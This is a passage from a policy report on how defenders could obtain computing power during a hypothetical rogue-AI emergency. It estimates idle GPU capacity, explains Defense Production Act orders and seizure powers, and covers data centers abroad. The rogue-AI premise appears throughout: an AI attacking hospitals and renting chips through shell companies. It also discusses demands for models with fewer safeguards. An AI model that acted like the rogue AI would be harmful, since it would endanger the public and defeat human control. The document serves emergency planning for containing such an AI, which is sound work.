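The remaining 6 to 10 million were used for other work. Meta and Google use large AI models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and these models may take up around half of Meta's fleet. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own models for companies. Smaller AI developers, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), image generators, robotics and biology use some of the rest. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown, so any single figure for "the world's inference compute" involves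 a lot of guessing.

### Four meanings of utilization

An operator who reports 95% utilization and an engineer who reports 30% may be describing the same machines. Four measures are in common use:

- the share of chips under contract to a customer
- the share allocated to a job
- the share active at a given moment
- useful calculations as a share of the theoretical peak

In a hypothetical cluster of 100 racks, each with 72 GB200 chips, one customer rents all the racks to run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. Five racks are spares. The other 95 are active 98% of the time, and each handles 100 requests at once, reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000 per request.

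Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives formulas for how long this takes. The rack has to read the whole model from memory, about 500 gigabytes, each time it writes one more token for all its users. At the chips' rated speeds, a batch of 100 requests needs about 130 milliseconds of calculation and 920 milliseconds of moving data. The two can overlap, so the batch takes about 920 milliseconds, and the calculating circuits do useful work for 14% of that time. In the real tests that Epoch used to calibrate its formulas, memory reached only about 30% of its rated speed, which stretches the batch to about three seconds and cuts the share of time spent on useful calculation to about 4%.

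| Measure | In this cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Under contract | 100 of 100 racks | 100% |
| Allocated to a job | 95 of 100 racks | 95% |
| Active | 95 racks, 98% of the time | 93% |
| Useful calculations | Active racks reach 4% of peak | about 4% |

This cluster's idle capacity is the five spare machines, plus the 2% of the time when the others have no work. On the active racks, the calculating circuits are waiting for data, but a second model would need the same memory and connections to it, so it would be wrong to count 96% of the cluster as free.

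The low score does leave room for more of the same work. If each rack took 200 requests at once instead of 100, moving the data would take only about 5% longer, so the rack would produce nearly twice as much. Epoch finds that this gain continues up to about 870 users per rack for requests of this length, but only up to about 130 when each request has 25,000 tokens to read. Defenders willing to use a model that a provider already runs could therefore add their requests to half-full batches without anyone giving up a machine. But providers fill their batches when they can because it saves them money.

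### What operators have measured

Most of the detailed public measurements are old and come from fleets that were small by today's standards. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, Jeon and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 100,000 jobs on a Microsoft cluster over 75 days in late 2017. Activity counters showed that chips assigned to jobs were active about 52% of the time on average. Users were training small models then, and their chips often waited for data or for other chips.

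Large language models changed that. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) reports readings from similar counters on 4,704 Nvidia A100 chips at Shanghai AI Laboratory between March and August 2023. The median reading was 97% in one cluster and 99% in the other. But the counters register a chip as active whenever it is running anything, so they don't measure how much useful calculation it does.

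Meta's engineers have published figures for two of the other measures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024) covers 11 months on two clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Jobs occupied 83% of one cluster and 85% of the other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that training on up to 16,000 H100s performed useful calculations at 38% to 43% of the chips' theoretical peak, even though Meta's engineers kept the chips as busy as they could.

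The 15–17% of Meta's research chips without a job is the closest thing we have to a measurement of idle capacity. It probably overstates what defenders would find now, because some of those chips were broken or sat in gaps too small for the next job in the queue, and commercial operators in 2026 have stronger reasons to fill every machine than a research group did in 2023.

### Evidence of shortage in 2026

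The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. It also agreed to pay a competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A company with a cheaper option wouldn't rent from a competitor on this scale. Anthropic's compute bill was around $3 billion in the first quarter and reportedly about $6 billion in the second. By the third, it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

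Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4-fold. The demand estimate is rough because it mixes small models with large ones.

However, the same analysis found that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have handled all the tokens the world was processing, about 5 billion a second, with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, if requests weren't too long. Those chips were only about 40% of the stock. So there were enough chips to run the world's chatbots and agents, but many chips were being used to train models, run experiments or rank advertisements.

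Chips can also be idle during a shortage of chips to rent. A customer who has reserved a thousand GPUs for three years keeps them even when it has no work for them, and the provider can't rent them to anyone else. High prices show that few chips are uncontracted, but they are much weaker evidence of how many are idle.

### Where the headroom is

**Quiet hours** are probably the largest source of idle compute. People ask fewer questions at night and businesses ask fewer at weekends. Anthropic sets peak-hour quotas, so the difference is probably big enough to be worth managing. But demand falls less for a service with customers on several continents than for a local one. Research and training also continue around the clock, and a developer can move its own experiments onto chips its chatbot isn't using.

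**Spare machines** are available at once, but operators keep them to replace machines that fail. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If defenders took all the spares from a run like that, the next failures could stop it, so taking even idle machines could displace existing work.

**Unsold capacity** at the big clouds must be close to zero at current prices. Smaller providers with older chips may have some.

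**Chips without power** are the largest pool on paper, at 10 to 21 million H100-equivalents if the extrapolation above is right. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of the chips Google owns and 74% of those Meta owns are running. It derived both figures from an assumed delay of about six weeks to six months before chips start running. The delay may be getting shorter. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it took weeks.

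Defenders can't use servers that haven't been installed, so this pool adds nothing in the first hours, but it matters more over a month. A running fleet that grows 2.6-fold a year grows about 8% a month, so about 2.6 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents of new machines would start up in the month after an alarm. Diverting them wouldn't interrupt any running jobs, but it would break commitments to the customers already waiting for most of them.

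### A range for capacity that displaces nobody

No published measurement covers the whole commercial fleet, so the range below depends on judgment about each source. The range excludes machines that haven't started up yet.

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | 1% | 8% |
| Spare machines | 0.5% | 3% |
| Unsold capacity | 0.5% | 3% |
| Total share of running compute | 2% | 14% |

The low figure for quiet hours assumes that a third of running compute is used to answer live requests, demand falls 20% below its peak, and operators leave 15% of the freed compute idle. The high figure assumes that half of running compute is used for live requests, demand falls 40% below its peak, and 40% of the freed compute stays idle. At the busiest hour of the day, this row would be close to zero in both cases.

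With 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents running, these shares come to between 0.6 and 6 million. The top of the range is close to the share that Meta's research clusters left unassigned, but the bottom fits the tight market of 2026 better. If the alarm comes at a quiet hour, the idle share seems most likely to be around 5%, or 2 million. These figures are worldwide and still include chips that defenders couldn't legally use or that wouldn't suit the work.

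Even the low figure is a lot of compute for most defensive jobs. Epoch's most cautious estimate, which assumes very long requests, is that a million H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips can generate about 60 million tokens a second with a model the size of Kimi K2.6. At that rate, 0.6 million H100-equivalents free for eight hours a day could generate about a trillion tokens daily, roughly 50 times Maven's wartime peak of around 20 billion a day.

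## Getting legal authority over commercial capacity in the United States

Private companies own nearly all of this idle capacity, and customers have contracts for much of it. The US government can ask for it, pay for it or compel the owners to provide it. The main law for compelling them is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president direct private companies for national defense. Because ownership is concentrated, orders to five American hyperscalers could in principle cover most of the supply, although data centers abroad raise separate legal problems.

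### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order that the supplier must fill ahead of ordinary ones. The president has delegated the power to issue rated orders for most resources, including cloud computing, to the Commerce Department. Other departments cover food, energy, health supplies, civil transportation and water. Commerce authorizes other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, to issue rated orders for approved programs. Under Commerce's regulation as of April 2025, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a private company can issue a rated order only if it has received one itself or has specific permission.

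A data center also needs electricity and network links, which come under other rules. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) describes a September order that lets the Interior and Energy departments use the Act's energy powers. Interior issued its own rules for rated energy orders in December, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Commerce's system also excludes some communications services.

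A rated order must include a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a notice that it is a rated order. "Immediately" doesn't count as a delivery date, and the buyer can't order more than it needs. Officials therefore have to decide roughly what they want to run before they can place an order for machines.

Priority orders carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 servers, with 300 committed to a DO-rated military contract and 700 to ordinary customers. A new DO order for 800 servers could displace all the ordinary customers but not the military contract, so the company would have to reject it and offer the earliest date it could meet. A DX order for 800 could take all 700 servers from ordinary customers and 100 from the military contract. The Commerce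 Department can also issue a directive that outranks any rated order.

The supplier normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (Federal Register, 2014) introduced shorter deadlines for emergencies. An order can require an answer within six hours if a hazard has already occurred, or within 12 hours if one is imminent. A rogue AI attack would probably qualify, because federal emergency law defines hazards to include accidental and man-caused events. These deadlines apply only to the supplier's answer, and the machines may arrive much later.

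The obligation also passes down the supply chain. A model developer that needs more servers to fill a rated order must place a rated order with its cloud provider, under the same emergency deadline. If each company waits the full six hours before ordering from the next, a chain of three companies takes 18 hours.

A supplier can't refuse because ordinary customers are using the machines, and it can't charge the government more than it charges others. It can refuse, unless Commerce overrides it, in several cases, including these:

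- The buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier doesn't provide the item or service.
- The supplier has the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

Willfully disobeying the Act is a crime, with a maximum penalty under the Act of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, although general sentencing law may allow larger fines. Because $10,000 is less than a third of the estimated price of one GB200 chip, a large company would worry more about its executives going to prison, a court ordering it to comply, or losing future government business.

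### Moving up the queue or taking over the supply

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains powers of very different strength. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the priorities power, which lets the government go ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, from the powers to compel contracts and to allocate supplies. Agencies routinely use the priorities power, including for software and IT services, and its legality is well established.

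The president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he or she considers necessary. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited by Rozenshtein, presidents have barely used it since, although both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic.

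The boundary between the powers is blurred, because companies already have to accept ordinary rated orders. Forcing a company to supply something it doesn't normally sell, or reassigning a whole industry's capacity, remains largely untested.

Commerce's rules include a tool that would suit compute, the "set-aside," which makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. For example, Commerce could order each hyperscaler to reserve 5% of its accelerators and decide later which agency gets them. But before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must make two findings, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. The first is that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and the second is that the government has no other way to meet its needs without significantly disrupting the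 civilian market. The shortage of 2026 would make the first finding easy to defend.

The three requests that defenders are most likely to make would fare differently:

| Request | Priorities power | Compelled contracts and allocation |
|---|---|---|
| More API access | Strong, because developers already sell it | Rarely needed |
| A whole cluster | Strong if the owner rents out clusters, weak if it keeps them for itself | Probably needed for own-use clusters, and barely tested |
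| A modified model | Weak, unless the developer already sells that version | Legally contested |

**API access** is the easiest. An API is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. The developer can serve the government's requests first, and nobody has to copy model weights to a new site. But ordinary terms of use forbid breaking into other people's computers, so for a hunter/killer AI the government would be asking for different terms as well as faster service.

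For **a whole cluster**, a lot depends on whether the owner has sold any of its capacity in the past two years. If it has kept its training clusters entirely to itself, it could try to use the own-use exception. If it has sold some capacity, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or the share it sold, whichever is greater. SpaceXAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so it would have trouble arguing that it doesn't supply clusters. But taking Colossus 1 would mean taking it from Anthropic, whose models the defenders might want to run.

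Requests for **a modified model** depend on whether the modified version counts as an existing product. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer cybersecurity safeguards, to organizations that apply and qualify. A government agency could therefore argue that it is asking for an existing product if it requests that version, but not if it requests one that no customer can get.

### The threat against Anthropic

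The Pentagon came close to testing these powers in February 2026. It had originally agreed to a contract with Anthropic that ruled out using the company's models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24, he gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept those terms and threatened to invoke the Act.

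According to Rozenshtein, if the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that the product was the same because the weights and capabilities wouldn't change. The priorities power might not be enough, because a supplier can refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, but Commerce could override that refusal. The government could also use the allocation power, which explicitly covers the conditions of supply.

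Anthropic could argue that the government would be demanding a new product, because the limits were part of the service and it sold Claude to nobody without them. Baker reports that some agencies think the Act lets them demand products a company doesn't normally make, but he argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had a sure case. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

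A demand to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would be harder to defend because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Act. But Anthropic could argue that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, a question that courts haven't settled.

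The Pentagon had just threatened to treat Anthropic's technology as essential to national defense, but instead designated the company a supply-chain risk and moved its work to other models, so no court ruled on these legal questions.

A rogue AI emergency would remove some of the conflict, since few developers would object in principle to stopping the AI, though they might still object to a particular method. If the Pentagon wanted a model with its safeguards removed to hunt the rogue AI, the developer might reasonably fear that this model would be dangerous too.

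Officials can also threaten to use the Act without issuing an order. In November, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using it to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Act doesn't let a president choose a company's executives, but an unnamed official said it could be used to force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). Orders like that would affect who gets new chips but would do little for defenders who need running machines right away.

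### An Act that expires on December 11

Most of the Act, including Title I, expires on December 11, 2026. A stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2 (Williams, 2026) moved the date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). As of December 5, Congress doesn't appear to have passed a further extension.

The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The first lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed an order delegating similar powers under the Selective Service Act, and Commerce's regulation still cites the order. The Pentagon could fall back on the Selective Service Act, but that law covers articles and materials for the armed forces, so it would be a weak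 basis for ordering cloud services for a civilian cyber agency.

Some sections of the Act never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies that comply with orders. If the other sections lapsed, the government would lose its power to compel companies, but they would still have a lawful way to cooperate.

A law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats expires on the same day, and defenders would need it too. Banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If it lapsed, companies might hesitate to hand over the records that defensive models would search. The stopgap also generally bars the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026, so officials would probably have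 to buy emergency computing under an existing program.

Congress may renew Title I in a narrower form. The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031, by 41 votes to 0 in April. At present, the president can use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, he could use it only to address one of three things:

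- a national emergency that he has declared
- a natural disaster that he has declared
- a public health emergency that the health secretary has declared

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill had no Senate counterpart as of August 13. The bill responds to a real concern about overuse of the Defense Production Act (DPA). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that the DPA has become a general tool of economic intervention under presidents of both parties.

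The bill would probably delay access to compute very little once everyone agreed there was an emergency, because a president can declare one in a day. It would matter more before then, while the threat was still uncertain. In the first weeks of something like the OpenAI incident, a government that suspected a problem might want to use rated orders to get computing capacity for an investigation, but officials might be reluctant to declare a national emergency over a suspicion.

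### Voluntary help and voluntary agreements

An owner that wants to help doesn't have to wait for the government to get legal authority. Cloud companies would have good reasons to help, since the rogue AI might be attacking their customers or taking over their machines.

A willing company's main legal obstacle is its existing contracts, because it may owe damages to a paying customer it cuts off to make room for defenders. The Defense Production Act protects a company that does this under an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so a willing company may still ask for one. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court extended this protection to informal requests. Officials had pressed an aircraft maker to put military work first during the Vietnam War, which delayed its deliveries to the airline. An urgent call from the Pentagon might therefore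 be enough, but a company's lawyers would much prefer a written request.

A company that decides on its own to help the government faces little antitrust risk. The risk arises when competitors agree among themselves who will give up which machines and at what price. Title VII of the Act allows such coordination through voluntary agreements. First, the president must find that conditions may threaten national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials then give public notice of their meetings with the companies and work out a plan with them. The attorney general must conclude that no less anticompetitive plan would achieve the same purpose. Once the government publishes the agreement, companies that follow it have a defense against antitrust claims.

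The president's part in invoking the Defense Production Act can be quick. Trump made a finding under the act in a June 11 memorandum to Hegseth, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) attributes his use of the act to munitions shortages after the war with Iran.

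The rest takes longer. During the pandemic, President Trump delegated the power to make these agreements on March 27, 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting on May 21, and an agreement on medical supplies took effect on August 17, nearly five months after the delegation. Officials could move faster in a worse emergency, but an agreement is unlikely to help in the first week unless it is already in place when the emergency begins.

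### Emergency powers and requisition

Other emergency laws fit compute less well. The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, with compensation. It might cover the network links into a data center, but it is much harder to apply to the accelerators inside. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, if the threat comes largely from abroad. The government could use it to cut a rogue AI off from foreign accounts or rented servers, but it offers little basis for using an American company's chips. The Supreme Court recently rejected Trump's attempt to use the act to impose broad tariffs.

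Requisition means the government takes property for its own use and pays for it. The original Defense Production Act granted this power in Title II, which lapsed in 1953. A wartime law that is still in force (reproduced by Justia) lets the president place compulsory orders for "ships or war material". It applies only "in time of war", and a rogue AI isn't an enemy state. The law was also written for shipyards and arms factories, so it is hard to apply to a cloud service.

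A president could seize data centers even without legal authority. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He left the companies' presidents in charge as operating managers for the government. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to seize the mills, but only 55 days after he had done so. A president who seized data centers could similarly have use of the machines during the worst month of the emergency, even if a court later ruled against the seizure.

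Compensation wouldn't necessarily delay a seizure. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it can generally pay afterwards. It might have to pay for lost customers as well as the machines. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha, and in 1949 the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the lost value of its customer base as well as the use of its plant. A cloud company could make the same claim if its customers left for good. At the price Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 would cost up to $1.25 billion a month, before any claims for lost customers.

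The published proposals closest to emergency requisition mostly do not involve seizing anything. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency. These agreements, like SCSP's proposed compute reserve, would have to be in place before the crisis. Denying compute to the rogue AI, as Gruetzemacher suggests, is simpler, because officials can switch off a data center without knowing how to run it.

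Running a data center requires the owner's engineers, who hold the passwords and know which job is on which machine. The Defense Production Act's priority powers don't extend to employment contracts, so the government could order the company to provide a service but couldn't use Title I to conscript its staff. If the engineers walked out, the government would control the chips but be unable to use them. Requisition is therefore most useful for settling who pays and who is liable when the owner is already willing to cooperate. Against an unwilling owner, it would probably yield much less compute than the size of the data center suggests.

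### How long each route would take

The ranges below are rough estimates of the time from the alarm until an owner agrees or has to comply. They don't include clearing the machines or loading new software. The low end of each range assumes that officials already have a draft order and someone authorized to sign it. Every route under Title I assumes that the Act hasn't lapsed.

| Route | Likely delay | Main legal risk |
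|---|---|---|
| Voluntary help, using idle machines | Under an hour to 1 day | Little |
| Voluntary help, displacing customers | A few hours to 3 days | Customers sue for damages |
| Emergency rated order for an existing service | 8 hours to 3 days | Dispute over terms of use |
| Ordinary rated order | 2 to 3 weeks | Little |
| Allocation order for own-use clusters | 3 days to 2 weeks | A court suspends the order |
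| Compelled changes to a model | Several weeks, possibly never | A court blocks the order |
| New voluntary agreement among competitors | 1 to 5 months | Little, once in force |
| Seizure without clear authority | 1 to 3 days | A court reverses it within weeks |

The eight hours for an emergency rated order include two to write and sign it and six for the supplier to answer. A supplier can accept sooner, but it legally has the full six hours. In the first hour, defenders would therefore have only the computing power they already control and whatever owners choose to give them.

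The estimate for allocation relies mainly on an example from the pandemic. On April 3, 2020, Trump told FEMA to keep scarce protective equipment in the country, and FEMA's allocation rule took effect on April 7. Stopping exports is much simpler than reassigning machines that thousands of customers are using, so four days is probably close to the minimum for a first attempt to allocate compute.

Lawsuits would more likely interrupt the work than delay its start. Rozenshtein expects a company that objects to comply under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A judge would be reluctant to stop defensive work during a visible attack, especially if the government wanted only priority for an existing service and was paying the normal price. A restraining order would be more likely if the government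 had demanded a modified model, or if the evidence of an emergency was classified or disputed. Defenders could then lose access to a cluster in the second week, after spending the first getting their software to run on it.

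## Reaching compute abroad and pooling with allies

The legal routes described so far apply mainly to machines in the United States. More than a quarter of the world's AI compute is in other countries, and defenders would need some mix of foreign consent, company cooperation and US pressure to use it.

### Where the chips are

The table's estimate for each location is its share of the compute delivered since 2022 multiplied by the 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2026.

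| Location | Share | H100-equivalents running |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 22–30 million |
| China | about 10% | 3–4 million |
| Everywhere else | about 18% | 6–8 million |

Some chips that trade records place in Malaysia may be in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that smuggling would explain.

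China's individual sites are also small. It has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centers (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's.

Other countries plan to build much more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects regional shares of AI computing, lists these announced projects of a gigawatt (GW) or more:

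| Country | Announced capacity |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW |
| India | 5 GW |
| South Korea | 4 GW |
| Canada | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW |

The largest site operating today has about 1 GW, so most of this capacity wouldn't help in an emergency next year. The Emirati project, a campus in Abu Dhabi, was announced in May 2025 along with a deal to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). If all of those were Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they would add 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year.

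Companies often choose these places because they can get electricity there quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, and ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive locations. A lot of future compute may therefore be in countries that aren't close US allies.

### Who controls a foreign data center

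At least four parties can influence how a data center abroad is used. The state where the data center stands controls the police, the power supply and the cables. The state where the owner is incorporated can give the owner orders and punish executives who ignore them. The operator can log in from another continent and stop or start jobs. The customer has a contract and often holds the passwords and encryption keys for its own data.

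These parties can all be from different countries. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Malaysian law governs the building, US export law applies to the chips, and the customer is Chinese.

In an emergency, the four kinds of control could conflict. Suppose an American cloud company runs a site in Abu Dhabi through an Emirati subsidiary, and a state-backed Emirati company has leased all 20,000 of its accelerators. A rogue AI is attacking American hospitals, and the US government orders the cloud company to turn the site over to defensive work.

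Engineers in Seattle could probably stop the customer's jobs within minutes. But the customer could sue in an Emirati court, where a US law excusing the broken contract may count for little. If the Emirati government objected, it could tell the subsidiary's staff not to cooperate or cut the site's network link. The defenders would then have no machines there and would have angered a government whose help they might need to shut down copies of the rogue AI in the Gulf.

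Asking Emirati leaders first would probably work better. They could tell a state-backed customer to release some of the machines, and the operator would then be acting lawfully in both countries. That might take a day if the two governments already trusted each other's account of the emergency, and much longer if they didn't.

### What US law can demand of an American company abroad

Title I of the Defense Production Act doesn't say whether priority orders cover work done in foreign facilities. US courts presume that a law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a company would have a reasonable argument against an order that named its site in Abu Dhabi.

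Officials could partly avoid this problem by ordering a quantity of computing from the company's US headquarters without naming a site. The company might then run the defensive work in Virginia and make room for it by moving willing customers to Finland, so the Finnish machines would help without running any defensive work.

An American parent company can also lose control of a foreign subsidiary. In 1965, the US Treasury told the Fruehauf Corporation to make its French subsidiary cancel a sale of truck trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court in Paris, which appointed an administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. A foreign court today could similarly appoint an administrator to run a subsidiary's data center.

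The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, when investigators have a warrant or another valid legal demand. Defenders could use it to get the records of an overseas account that a rogue AI had rented, but not to run a program on the server that held those records.

Export controls come closer to giving the US government power over computing, because they let it withhold advanced chips from a company or forbid certain uses of them. The government can use these controls to block a customer from using a machine, but not to choose who uses it next.

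### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A new Commerce Department rule, in force since November 19, 2026, extends export controls to some rented chips. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) had already set a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even those outside China. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else had imported. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the new rule should stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

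Under the US rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centers count together toward it.

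The rule also covers chips whose use changes after they arrive. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, or they risk losing access to future chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses, although companies headquartered in the United States are generally exempt.

The rule helps defenders mostly by giving the US government leverage over operators. The government could try to make emergency access a condition of future licenses, though it would have to do so before the emergency. An operator that drops a Chinese customer also frees some machines, but it can rent them to any other lawful customer. Operators will also have to learn more about their large customers, which could help investigators trace a rogue AI that rents chips through a shell company.

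One of the changes could help more directly. The rule formally removes an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce. A developer that wants to copy its model to an allied data center therefore has one fewer legal worry.

Host governments have responded cautiously to the new US rules on AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister said within three days that data center operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and officials then began preparing advice for them. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore was still assessing the effects. Malaysia had a strong reason to agree quickly, because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021 and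 depends on American chips. But giving up machines that Malaysian companies use would be a larger concession than turning away a Chinese customer.

### The Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

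AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which back one another up. They are far enough apart that a fire or power cut shouldn't affect more than one. But they are all within 100 kilometers of each other (Chan, *Iran's revenge*, 2026), so one military campaign can easily reach them all. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard backup plans failed (TeleGeography, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

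The damage lasted far longer than any emergency considered here. In September, AWS said it couldn't restore anything that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or surviving copies.

Nobody has published how many AI accelerators Amazon lost, and these were general cloud sites, so the loss can't be subtracted from the world total. The customers who moved also took up machines elsewhere. In a market this tight, defenders could lose capacity both at the damaged site and in the regions that absorb its customers.

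Hostile states have drones, though a rogue AI probably wouldn't. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and a Gulf site doing defensive work for the US government could become a target for the same reason. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would put about five times the power of Colossus 2 in one place. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

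### What allies could lend within days

The quickest way to move work to an allied country is through a cloud company's own network. AWS has 39 regions, and its customers can start jobs in most of them with the tools they use at home. A willing company could probably begin scanning code on idle machines in Ireland or Japan on the first day, as long as the host government didn't object and the company was allowed to put the model there. Slow links between continents wouldn't matter much for scanning code.

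Government arrangements are slower or smaller. The Pentagon has **security-of-supply arrangements** with more than a dozen countries, including Australia, Britain, Japan and India. Each side promises to help the other get priority from its defense suppliers. The promises aren't legally binding, companies in many partner countries join voluntarily, and officials designed the system for goods like aircraft parts. It could help with a server shortage over several weeks, but it probably couldn't secure cloud capacity within days.

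**Public supercomputers** are easier to redirect because governments control them and most users are researchers. EU rules let the European Commission request direct access for emergency services to the machines that member states fund jointly. The largest of these, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation and provides less than 0.1% of the world's running compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

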